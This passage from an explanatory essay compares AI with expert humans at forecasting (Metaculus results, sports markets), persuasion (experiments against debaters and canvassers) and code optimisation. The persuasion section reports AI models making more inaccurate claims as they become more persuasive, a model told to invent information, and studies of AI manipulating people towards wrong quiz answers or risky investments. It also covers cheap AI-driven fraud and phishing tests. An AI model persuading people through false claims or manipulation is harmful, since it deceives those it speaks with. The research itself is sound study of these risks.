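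That single decision proves little. If the true chance of a cut was 92%, a forecast of 100% was overconfident but would still have scored perfectly 92 times in 100. The claim of a consistent lead matters more because, if true, it would mean that even a large market with strong incentives has avoidable error in its prices.

### Bots against the Metaculus Pros

Metaculus runs a test that avoids many of these problems, although Hatch stresses that its Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters. In the spring 2026 season, ten Pros and many AI bots answered the same 99 questions, on subjects from elections to petrol prices. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes and could not see what the Pros had said.

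Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten Pros and, separately, those of the ten best bots. It chose these bots by their results on other questions, so that good luck on the shared questions could not get a bot into the team. For each question, it then compared the probabilities that the two teams had given to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A negative score means that the Pros did better than the bots. The table gives the average score for each season. The latest average comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The third column shows the probability the bots would have to give an outcome that happened to get each average score, if the Pros gave it 70%.

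| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Equivalent forecast if the Pros say 70% | Were the Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% | No |

Good Judgment had cited the Pros' large lead in every season as evidence that people were still better. The two 2026 seasons do not support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the spring season ran from −4.9 to 2.4, equivalent to the bots forecasting between 67% and 72% when the Pros forecast 70%, so it is unlikely that either team was far ahead.

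The summer result is closer to zero but less precise. Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. He found that the change between spring and summer was not statistically significant, so the two results can't show whether the bots are still improving relative to the Pros or have levelled off.

Individual Pros did better against individual bots than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. One likely reason is that each Pro had already seen the others' forecasts, so combining them added little, while the bots had worked separately and gained more from being combined. But adding bots didn't always help, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the Pros.

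### The Metaculus Cup of September 2026

AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that anyone can enter. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus users in July gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. On 5 September, bots finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. This may mean that a bot's accuracy now depends mostly on the underlying model and that elaborate additions matter little. It may also mean that luck decides much of the ranking.

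There is good evidence that luck affects the Cup's rankings. The Cup has only about 50 questions, and partway through the summer, only two of the top ten people from spring were still in the top ten, while one well-regarded bot had dropped to 40th. The entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions resolve within four months. The Cup shows that bots can compete with strong human entrants, but the comparison with the Pros is better evidence of how the best bots compare with the best humans.

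Another contest, the autumn Cup announced by Metaculus (2026), runs until 1 January 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites people and AI agents to compete on questions that resolve by the end of 2027.

### The case for a low ceiling

The best-known evidence that forecasts can't improve much comes from sports. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting and prediction markets with polls and very simple models, using more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and about 100 films. Participants in these markets have good reasons to use all the information they can find.

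Their football model started from the fact that home teams win 58% of games and adjusted for each team's record:

chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's share of recent wins − visitors' share) / 2

If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors had won 8 of theirs, the model put the home team's chance of winning at 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 71%. It did not include injuries, weather, tactics or any other factor.

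Goel and colleagues then measured how well each method predicted the final difference in points. The Las Vegas betting market had a typical error of 13.3 points. The simple model had an error of 13.7, only 3% worse, and the average forecast in an online contest had an error of 13.4. A forecast that ignored the teams and assumed only a home advantage had an error of 14.5. The researchers also tried to improve on the market by correcting for any bias towards particular teams, but the error remained 13.3. They suggested that prediction may face rather severe limits.

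The market's advantage looks larger than 3% on some other measures. The study also reports how well each method separated likely home wins from unlikely ones. By those figures, the market explained about 12% of the variation in who won, and the simple model about 8%. The market therefore explained about 50% more than the model, but both left about nine tenths of the variation unexplained.

Neither measure shows how much of the remainder anyone could have predicted. Several methods with similar errors may be close to the limit of what is predictable, or they may all lack the same knowledge. The performance of professional Go players also looked stable for decades before they learned better moves from machines. But football forecasters had been competing for large sums of money, which makes it less likely that they had all overlooked something simple.

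A market's advantage also depends on the forecasts it is compared with. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2010), in *Corporate prediction markets*, found that markets inside Google, Ford and a third company had mean squared errors as much as 25% lower than those of the companies' experts. The market's 3% advantage in football is equivalent to about 6% in squared error. The companies' experts made errors that their colleagues could correct, whereas the football model had already captured most of the information in the market's forecasts.

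Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to estimate how accurate predictions can get. They distinguished errors caused by inadequate data or models, which researchers could improve, from errors caused by unpredictability in the system. They first predicted how widely messages would spread on Twitter, then simulated messages spreading through an artificial network with a similar structure.

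In a simulation, unlike in history, researchers can start the same message from the same person many times and measure how much the results vary, which directly shows how much of the outcome can't be predicted. Martin and colleagues concluded that the realistic limits on accuracy were not very different from what they had already achieved. They expected the limits to be even lower in social systems where data are harder to obtain.

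Their study supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that irreducible error is high. But the estimate applies to the real Twitter only if messages spread there as they did in the simulation. The spread of viral messages is also especially hard to predict, because each person who shares one exposes others to it, so the effects of early accidents can multiply. Election forecasters, by contrast, can ask thousands of voters what they intend to do.

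Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 study, still thinks that forecasting has little room for improvement. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. He expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting in the next couple of years. In a footnote, he adds that an actual superintelligence might be a different matter.

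Reeves nevertheless rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's broader argument that chess is an exception and forecasting is typical of real work. He thinks forecasting is the exception, and that AI will eventually far exceed people at most things. He writes that judging AI by forecasting is like judging it by Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. If he is right, we could infer little about medicine or engineering from even a permanent tie between people and AI at forecasting.

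### Alexander's reply on sports

Alexander is about 70% confident that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best humans. His main reply to Reeves is that sports organisers deliberately make results unpredictable. Leagues limit what teams can spend on players and give weaker teams the first choice of new players, because few people would watch a contest with an obvious winner. Countries that might go to war have no such rules to keep them evenly matched.

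Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and repeated their analysis for games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one, about 37% of the total. The Las Vegas market's error in these games was 13.2 points and the simple model's was 13.5, so the market still had only a small advantage. Alexander acknowledges this test but doesn't find it convincing, because questions about world events seem to be much more predictable.

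He compares skilled forecasters with someone who answers 50% to every question. The best sports forecasts improved on this by about 0.04 Brier points, and the Pros on Metaculus improve on it by about 0.13. The Pros have already removed three times as much uncertainty as the sports results suggest is possible.

Part of this difference requires no skill. Metaculus reports that about 70% of its questions resolve to "no", so someone who knew only this could always give "yes" a 30% chance and score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is 0.04 better than guessing. Someone who always gave the home team a 58% chance would beat guessing by less than 0.01. After subtracting these gains, skill improves the Pros' scores by about 0.09 and the sports forecasters' by about 0.03, so Alexander's ratio of three still holds.

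The comparison proves that the sports limit does not apply to world events, but not that anyone can do much better than the Pros. Guessing 50% on every question scores 0.25, so an improvement of 0.13 leaves the Pros at about 0.12. If every question had a true chance of either 86% or 14%, the irreducible error would also be 0.12, and the Pros could not improve. If the true chances were 95% or 5%, the irreducible error would be about 0.05, and more than half of the Pros' remaining error would be avoidable.

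### Three yardsticks for future gains

Alexander doesn't claim to know the limit. He asks instead how good AI would become if its lead over the best people were as large as some earlier advance. On his scale, where the Pros score 35 and the best human team scores 40 to 50, he gets three answers:

- 56, if AI leads the best people by as much as prediction markets led simple models in the 2010 study;
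- 65, if it leads Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety leads ordinary professionals;
- 85, if the best people are as far from the limit in forecasting as he thinks they are in chess, which he takes to be about three times the gap between Samotsvety and the Pros.

To show what these scores mean, he imagines a market run by excellent forecasters that gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen. The three AIs would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. He thinks this would be valuable, since people usually consult a market to find out whether a chance is nearer 55% or 75%.

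Individual forecasts could move much further from 50% than an average of 54% suggests. Suppose a calibrated AI looks at many questions on which the market says 50%, and answers 64% to half of them and 36% to the rest. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group and 36% from the second, so its average forecast for those events is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or 54%. An AI that averaged 62% could be answering about 75% and 25%. The expected Brier score would fall from 0.25 to about 0.23 for the first AI and 0.19 for the second.

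Alexander warns that he guessed some of the reference points from rough calculations, which he increasingly relied on AI to do. The scale is logarithmic, so equal distances on it don't represent equal improvements in accuracy. The result from the second yardstick depends heavily on Samotsvety's score. If that score is 50, Samotsvety leads the Pros by 15 points, and adding another 15 gives 65. With the reviewer's figure of 40, the lead is 5 points and the same method gives only 45.

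The chess yardstick is even weaker. Adding three times Samotsvety's lead to its score gives 95 if the team scores 50 and 55 if it scores 40, so Alexander's 85 is one figure from a wide range. The size of the chess handicap also depends on how long people have to think, and there is no particular reason to expect the same gap in forecasting. The yardsticks help judge how large a gain would be normal by past standards, but they are not evidence that such a gain is possible.

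### Signs of avoidable error

Mistakes that a better forecaster could have avoided with the same information would be more direct evidence. Prediction markets seem to contain such mistakes. The Hindustan Times reports that one of the developers behind Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi. Alexander explains that an AI can check hundreds of markets a week and bet wherever it finds a poor price, while a person may need hours to study one. The developer told him that he couldn't do it again because the easy profits were gone. Such profits show that there were errors nobody skilled had taken the time to correct, but not that the AI would beat an expert team on a question both had studied.

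More thorough research may also improve forecasts. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, describes Preseen's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The author estimates an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He also notes that AI agents can't open some web pages that people read easily. He argues that such faults are easy to fix, so the agents have probably not reached their limit.

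This evidence bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a trained team with modest tools can extract almost everything the data contain. A team could hire a translator, but not for every question. If machines outperform people by reading more of what is already public, speed will matter more in forecasting than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

The clearest mistakes that human and AI forecasters share are about AI itself. In November 2026, Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that leading forecasters of both kinds had underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. He lists among their failures a forecast from that summer, which gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, during 2026. He says that people who specialise in AI have done better in the past, which suggests that superforecasters were making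 avoidable errors about AI.

A less damaging explanation is that forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together, so dozens of misses may amount to one piece of bad luck. Events that a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should also happen about one time in 20. Counting the misses as if they were independent can't show which explanation is right.

Researchers have done little testing on other kinds of questions. A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if something else happens first, such as the chance of a market crash if a particular party wins an election. About a year before Alexander's report, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. There is even less evidence about forecasts decades ahead, because researchers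 would have to wait that long to score them.

### What would prove each side wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not outperform human forecasters has held so far, despite claims that it was already false, because AI has at most matched them. But the prediction has only recently faced a serious test, because while AI was well behind, its results could not show whether the limit was near the human level or far above it.

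The prediction would fail if AI systems repeatedly beat a good human team on the same geopolitical questions, at the same time and with the same information. Reeves allows for a slight lead, so the size of the AI's lead matters. On questions where the human team says 50%, a calibrated AI at the lowest of Alexander's yardsticks would gain about 4 points a question by Metaculus's method, and one at the highest would gain about 12. Given the margin of error in summer 2026, a 4-point lead could easily go undetected in one season, but should show in the combined results of several. A 12-point lead would probably show in a single season.

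Alexander would be wrong if AI stopped improving at forecasting near the level of the best teams while it continued to improve at other work. In July 2026 he wrote that the answer should start to become clear within a year and be decisive after two. That may be too soon, because a short plateau could occur if the systems all use the same sources or make the same mistakes. The longer the plateau lasted through new models and methods, the stronger the evidence for a low ceiling would be.

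Human forecasters will complicate the comparison because the best of them already use AI for research. If the Pros adopt each improvement, they could stay level with the bots even as both become much more accurate, so a tie would not rule out a high ceiling on accuracy. Researchers can check whether both are improving by also scoring teams limited to the simple tools that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, and by comparing both sides over time with a fixed method, such as a formula based on past frequencies.

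The Forecasting Research Institute is trying a more direct measurement with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game, replay it many times from the same point and count how often each result occurs. This gives them a good estimate of p, which they can use to calculate the best possible Brier score and how far each forecaster is from it. They can also change one decision and replay the game to test conditional and causal forecasts. The game is simpler than world politics, so its limit won't be the same, but researchers can use it to test whether skilled forecasters fall well short of a known limit.

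## Whether AI can persuade better than the best people

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are near the limit rests on two examples, forecasting and persuasion. AI has at most matched skilled people at forecasting, but in typed conversations it has clearly beaten expert persuaders at changing opinions and raising small donations. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion concerns only persuading people to act against their own self-interest, which experiments have hardly begun to test. In AGI Friday, Reeves dismisses forecasting as a test of their wider argument but tentatively accepts persuasion as a meaningful one. In July 2026 he did not believe that AI was already superhuman at persuasion.

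### Opinions, how long they last, and actions

Most experiments measure a change in stated opinion. A participant rates her agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talks with a persuader, and rates it again. Researchers compare her group with a control group that chatted about something neutral. If the persuaded group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 48, the effect is 10 points. That difference doesn't show whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot, how long the change lasts, or whether anyone acts on it.

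Some of the change fades quickly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month after participants had talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, has led several of the largest experiments on AI persuasion.

To test whether AI can persuade people to act, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. In two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

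The models and methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for signatures, adding 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that let the model mix all the others added 23.7 points.

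One reason is that the two measures mostly reflect different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who did. Someone who moves from 20 to 35 on the scale has changed her opinion a good deal but still won't sign. Someone who already agreed may sign because a persuader asked her to do it now, without changing her opinion. A persuader may therefore do better than another at changing opinions but worse at getting signatures, or the reverse.

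### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think researchers often overlook whether the act goes against the person's self-interest. Their example is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of its tests, participants had nothing to lose because they only had to say whether they believed a claim. Other tests involved a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people often give to charity voluntarily, so persuading them to donate doesn't show that a machine could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

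The phrase "against their own self-interest" could mean that a person makes a sacrifice knowingly or by mistake. A man who sends his savings to a fraudster usually expects to make money, so the fraudster only has to mislead him about where his self-interest lies. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say whether they mean both. If the prediction covers mistakes, a machine could prove it wrong just by deceiving people much better than a trained person can.

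### The contest with debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test of human persuaders so far. In its four experiments, people and AI models tried to persuade 6,923 participants in 18,978 typed conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking with a person or an AI. Three of the experiments concerned ten British policies, such as raising the state pension age or keeping the monarchy, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers told the AI models to argue mainly by giving information, which had worked best in earlier experiments.

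The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to professionals. Some were the best performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

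| Persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI changed opinions by about 13 points, roughly 50% more than the debaters did before coaching. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 3.1 to 6.1 points. The highest estimate for any individual debater was 9.9 points, after coaching, which is still below the AI's average. But each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so estimates for individuals are rough.

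In two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions, and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Go professionals, by contrast, improved sharply once they could study stronger machines. The debaters may have had less to learn, because their main limit was how fast they could write.

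### How much of AI's lead came from speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI limited to about the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

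The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Participants also rated its arguments weaker and thought they had learned less. Their enjoyment fell too, but only about half as much as those ratings. Much of the AI's lead therefore probably came from making more claims, although slowing it also changed other things about the conversation.

These figures suggest diminishing returns from adding claims. The full-speed AI made about three times as many claims as the slowed one and had an effect 4.2 points larger, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. If that pattern continued, the AI would need to make 74 claims to gain another 2.6 points, and 148 to gain 2.6 more. At some point, people's reading speed, rather than the AI's writing speed, would limit the conversation.

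Speed mattered in typed conversation, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human slowness seldom matters outside games like chess. But the tie at equal speed fits their view that the best people already argue about as well as a machine can, at least when both have to be brief.

The experiment also put people at a disadvantage that the prediction does not assume. To keep out text written by AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Each also worked alone. A team that could paste from a file of checked facts would be the kind of team with simple tools that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and it could send far more than 54 words at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the interface may have slowed people down, but they did not test such a team.

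Speech might narrow the gap too. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while people commonly talk at around 150. An AI speaking aloud would have to keep to a pace the listener could follow, so it would lose much of its advantage.

### Whether a donation is against the donor's interest

In the fourth experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. According to the paper's June version, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.4p compared with the control group, and the AI by 17.2p.

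The AI was therefore nearly three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could have been from almost nothing to 12.8p. The difference of 10.8p is more reliable, with a confidence interval from 6.4p to 15.1p.

Donating is against a donor's interest only in the narrow financial sense that it leaves her poorer, since many people want to help children and are glad to have given. A better test is whether she would regret the decision if she knew all the relevant facts and had time to think. Few people would regret giving 17p to a well-known charity out of a bonus they had just received. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected a £20 donation as evidence a year earlier, so they can reject a £1 donation by the same standard.

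The donations still count against the reasoning behind the prediction, because experienced fundraisers were well short of the limit when they raised money by text for a familiar cause. Anyone who still expects human persuaders to be near the limit for harmful requests needs to explain why those requests are different. One possible reason is that people resist them so strongly that even an excellent persuader could gain little.

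Two other studies come closer to testing the prediction. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants took a quiz while a person or an AI tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Persuaders earned a bonus for success and quiz takers earned one for correct answers, so misled quiz takers lost money. But they lost it by mistake, and the human persuaders were not trained professionals. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), an AI urged participants to put more money into either a stable fund or a risky one, with a real bonus at stake. Whether the risky fund is against someone's interest depends on how much risk they want to take. To test the prediction, researchers would also need trained people to attempt the same task.

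The changes in opinion from the 2026 contest shrank substantially over time, whether an AI or a person had caused them. Hackenburg and colleagues found this in a follow-up survey from September 2026, which they added to the current version of their paper, retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, typically four and a half months after their conversation, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. A short-lived effect can still matter if the persuader needs only one decision, such as a vote tomorrow or a payment now.

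### Bigger models, better methods and falling accuracy

An earlier experiment seemed to show that AI persuasion was close to its limit. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) showed nearly 26,000 Americans a single message of 150 to 250 words about a policy. Researchers wrote some of the messages, and 24 language models of very different sizes wrote the rest.

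They first fitted a formula in which the effect grows with the logarithm of a model's size:

effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(number of parameters)

On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) adds 2.9 points, whether from 1 billion to 10 billion or from 10 billion to 100 billion. A curve that levels off sooner fitted the results slightly better. It implied that models ten times larger than the biggest in the study, which the researchers assumed to have 300 billion parameters, would gain less than one further point. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

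The likely reason is that larger models were more persuasive mainly because they more often wrote clearly, stayed on the subject and argued for the side they were assigned. The best models already did this almost every time, so there was little left to improve. The effective ceiling that Hackenburg and colleagues described applies only to how much larger models could add to the persuasiveness of a single message.

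Conversations with AI exceeded the apparent ceiling on how persuasive a single message can be. In the *Levers* experiments, which involved 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 issues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the *Levers* experiments were much larger. The ceiling was therefore a limit of the format, much as 18 digits was the limit of Faloon's first way of grouping them.

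Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several ways to make conversations more persuasive:

- Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added an estimated 1.6 points.
- Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this respect were 3.5 points apart.
- Instructions to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points, with a simple instruction to be persuasive, to 10.6.
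- Personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

They also tried generating many candidate replies and sending the most persuasive, which *Artificial Influence* (2023) had listed among the advantages of machines. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted which of at least 12 replies would change the participant's opinion most. This added 2.3 points for freely available models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

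Accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Conversations using that combination would contain about 22 checkable claims each, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average conversation contained between five and six checkable claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

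The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many factual claims probably runs short of accurate ones. If so, better models might be more accurate without being less persuasive. In the 2026 contest, some models were already more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

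### Persuasive force and reach

Persuasive force is how much one conversation changes the person in it, and reach is how many people have such a conversation. AI can increase both, but only force is relevant to the prediction that AI will not outperform trained people.

The canvassers in the 2026 contest earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33. If an AI conversation costs 10p, a campaign could spend £100 on either three conversations with canvassers or 1,000 with an AI. If each canvasser's conversation shifts an opinion by 6.9 points and each AI conversation by 12.8, the AI conversations would produce about 600 times as much total opinion change. Most of this difference comes from the AI's lower price, because each of its conversations is less than twice as persuasive as a canvasser's.

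Cheap persuasion can be harmful even when it is weak. If a fraudulent message costs a penny and succeeds with one person in 10,000, the fraudster spends £100 for each victim and profits if the average victim pays more than that. A trained person might persuade a much larger share of people, but could never talk to so many. AI could therefore make fraud much more common even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right about how persuasive it can be.

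The researchers paid participants for their time, but few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes of an ordinary day discussing the pension age with a stranger. If only one person in 100 accepts the invitation, holding the 1,000 conversations requires 100,000 invitations, and messaging services may block the sender. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in the petition study that getting people to engage may be harder than finding the right technique.

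### Commitment, warnings, rivals and high stakes

In the 2026 contest, ordinary disagreement did little to protect people from being persuaded by AI. AI's lead over the human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants who began with fairly low agreement and 3.7 points among those who began with fairly high agreement. But many people hold only loose opinions about museum exhibits or protest laws, and the experiments do not show whether AI would have the same advantage with someone whose religion, career or friendships depended on the belief.

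The evidence on warnings is also incomplete. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. A stronger warning might tell people that the AI's task is to change their minds, or that three in ten of its factual claims may be wrong.

Each participant also heard from only one side. In an election or a trial, a rival would answer, and two equally good AIs might largely cancel each other out. A person arguing directly against an AI could do worse than these results suggest, because someone who writes 54 words at a time can't rebut most of a 294-word message. The persuaders in the contest were also strangers, and AI's lead over them may not extend to people the listener knows and trusts, such as a friend or a family doctor.

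Persuasion is hardest to study when the stakes are high, because researchers cannot ethically try to talk people into serious harm. Security exercises are one way to come close. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing messages to see who gives away a password. A company could have an AI and a trained human team, with prepared material and any simple tools they liked, each make the same request to randomly chosen employees. Giving a password to a stranger is against an employee's interest, but the request would be fake, so nobody would be harmed.

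## Programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked

Programming and mathematics have almost no irreducible error. Anyone can time a program, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, so success in either doesn't depend on luck or on information that nobody can have. If a program runs more slowly than it could, or nobody has found a proof that exists, the cause is a lack of skill, time or computing power. Chess and Go also have almost no irreducible error, but far more people make a living from programming than from board games.

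Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone given the answer, 89 and 97, can confirm it in seconds. An AI system can therefore try many answers and discard those that fail, whereas a forecaster has to wait for the event to find out whether a forecast was right.

Some answers in mathematics and programming can't be fully checked. Even the best mathematicians can't prove or disprove some statements from the usual axioms. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so a program can pass them all and still fail later.

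Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people perform close to the limit of what is possible at tasks with high irreducible error, such as forecasting. That argument gives no reason to expect people to be near the limit in programming or mathematics, and large gains there wouldn't refute their predictions about forecasting. Such gains would count against their broader claim that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, especially if much other work can be checked in the same way.

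### How far ordinary code can be from the fastest

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and programs for graphics, physics and AI spend much of their time multiplying matrices. To find one number in the result, a program takes a row from the first matrix and a column from the second, multiplies the paired numbers and adds up the products. Computing the whole result for two matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns each takes 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 steps, or about 69 billion, each with one multiplication and one addition.

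The computer scientist Charles Leiserson uses matrix multiplication in an MIT course on making programs fast, and Gu, in *Algorithm Engineering*, borrows it as a case study for another course. To see why it makes a good example, imagine a computer with 16 processor cores, each running 3 billion cycles a second. A programmer first writes the calculation in plain Python, a popular language that is easy to write but slow to run, because the computer has to interpret each instruction as it goes. Suppose each step takes 600 cycles and only one core is working. The programmer can then make four changes:

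- Rewrite the program in a language such as C, which a compiler translates into the processor's own instructions beforehand. Suppose a step now takes 30 cycles, mostly spent waiting for numbers to arrive from the main memory.
- Work through the matrices in small blocks, so that the processor uses each number many times while it is in the cache, a small and very fast memory. Suppose a step now takes one cycle.
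- Divide the work among all 16 cores.
- Use vector instructions, which apply the same operation to several numbers at once. Suppose each core now completes eight steps per cycle.

| Version of the program | Speed-up from the latest change | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | – | 3.8 hours |
| Compiled language | 20-fold | 11 minutes |
| Better use of the cache | 30-fold | 23 seconds |
| All 16 cores | 16-fold | 1.4 seconds |
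| Vector instructions | 8-fold | 0.18 seconds |

No single change makes the program more than 30 times faster, but the gains multiply, so the last version is 76,800 times faster than the first. A programmer might be satisfied with the 20-fold gain from the first change and stop there, missing a further 3,840-fold gain.

In this example the programmer can know when to stop, because the last version keeps every core working at its full rate, and no program that carries out the same steps could run faster on that computer. Real programs fall somewhat short of the full rate, but the programmer can calculate by how much. The limit applies only to this method of multiplying matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that uses fewer multiplications for large matrices, and nobody knows the smallest number of operations needed.

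Starting from plain Python makes the gap look larger than it usually is. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), a post from the developers of a faster version of Python, describes Python as completely unsuited to this problem and the expected results as very exaggerated. Programmers who need to multiply large matrices normally call a library that specialists have already tuned. As with infections in the Michigan hospitals, the best practitioners may be close to the limit while ordinary practice is far from it.

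Ordinary code often stays slow for good reasons. Leiserson tells his students that speed is usually not what people care about most when they build software, and the students' first suggestions for what matters more are deadlines and cost. According to slides from the MIT course, tuning used to be common because machines were so limited. The Apple II of 1977 had 48 kilobytes of memory, and many programs of the period would not fit in memory without tuning.

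If speeding up a program would take a programmer a week, cost $3,000 and save $1,000 of computing, it isn't worth doing, but it becomes worthwhile if an AI system can do the same work for $50. AI could therefore make a great deal of software faster without beating the best specialist.

### Anthropic's test of training code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compares the company's Claude models with a skilled person on a coding test, which the company repeats with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

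Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. If the original code took an hour to run, it would take about 20 minutes after Opus 4's changes, 15 minutes after the researcher's and 69 seconds after Mythos Preview's.

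These are Anthropic's figures about its own product. The company warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. It considers the comparison between models, and between models and people, more informative.

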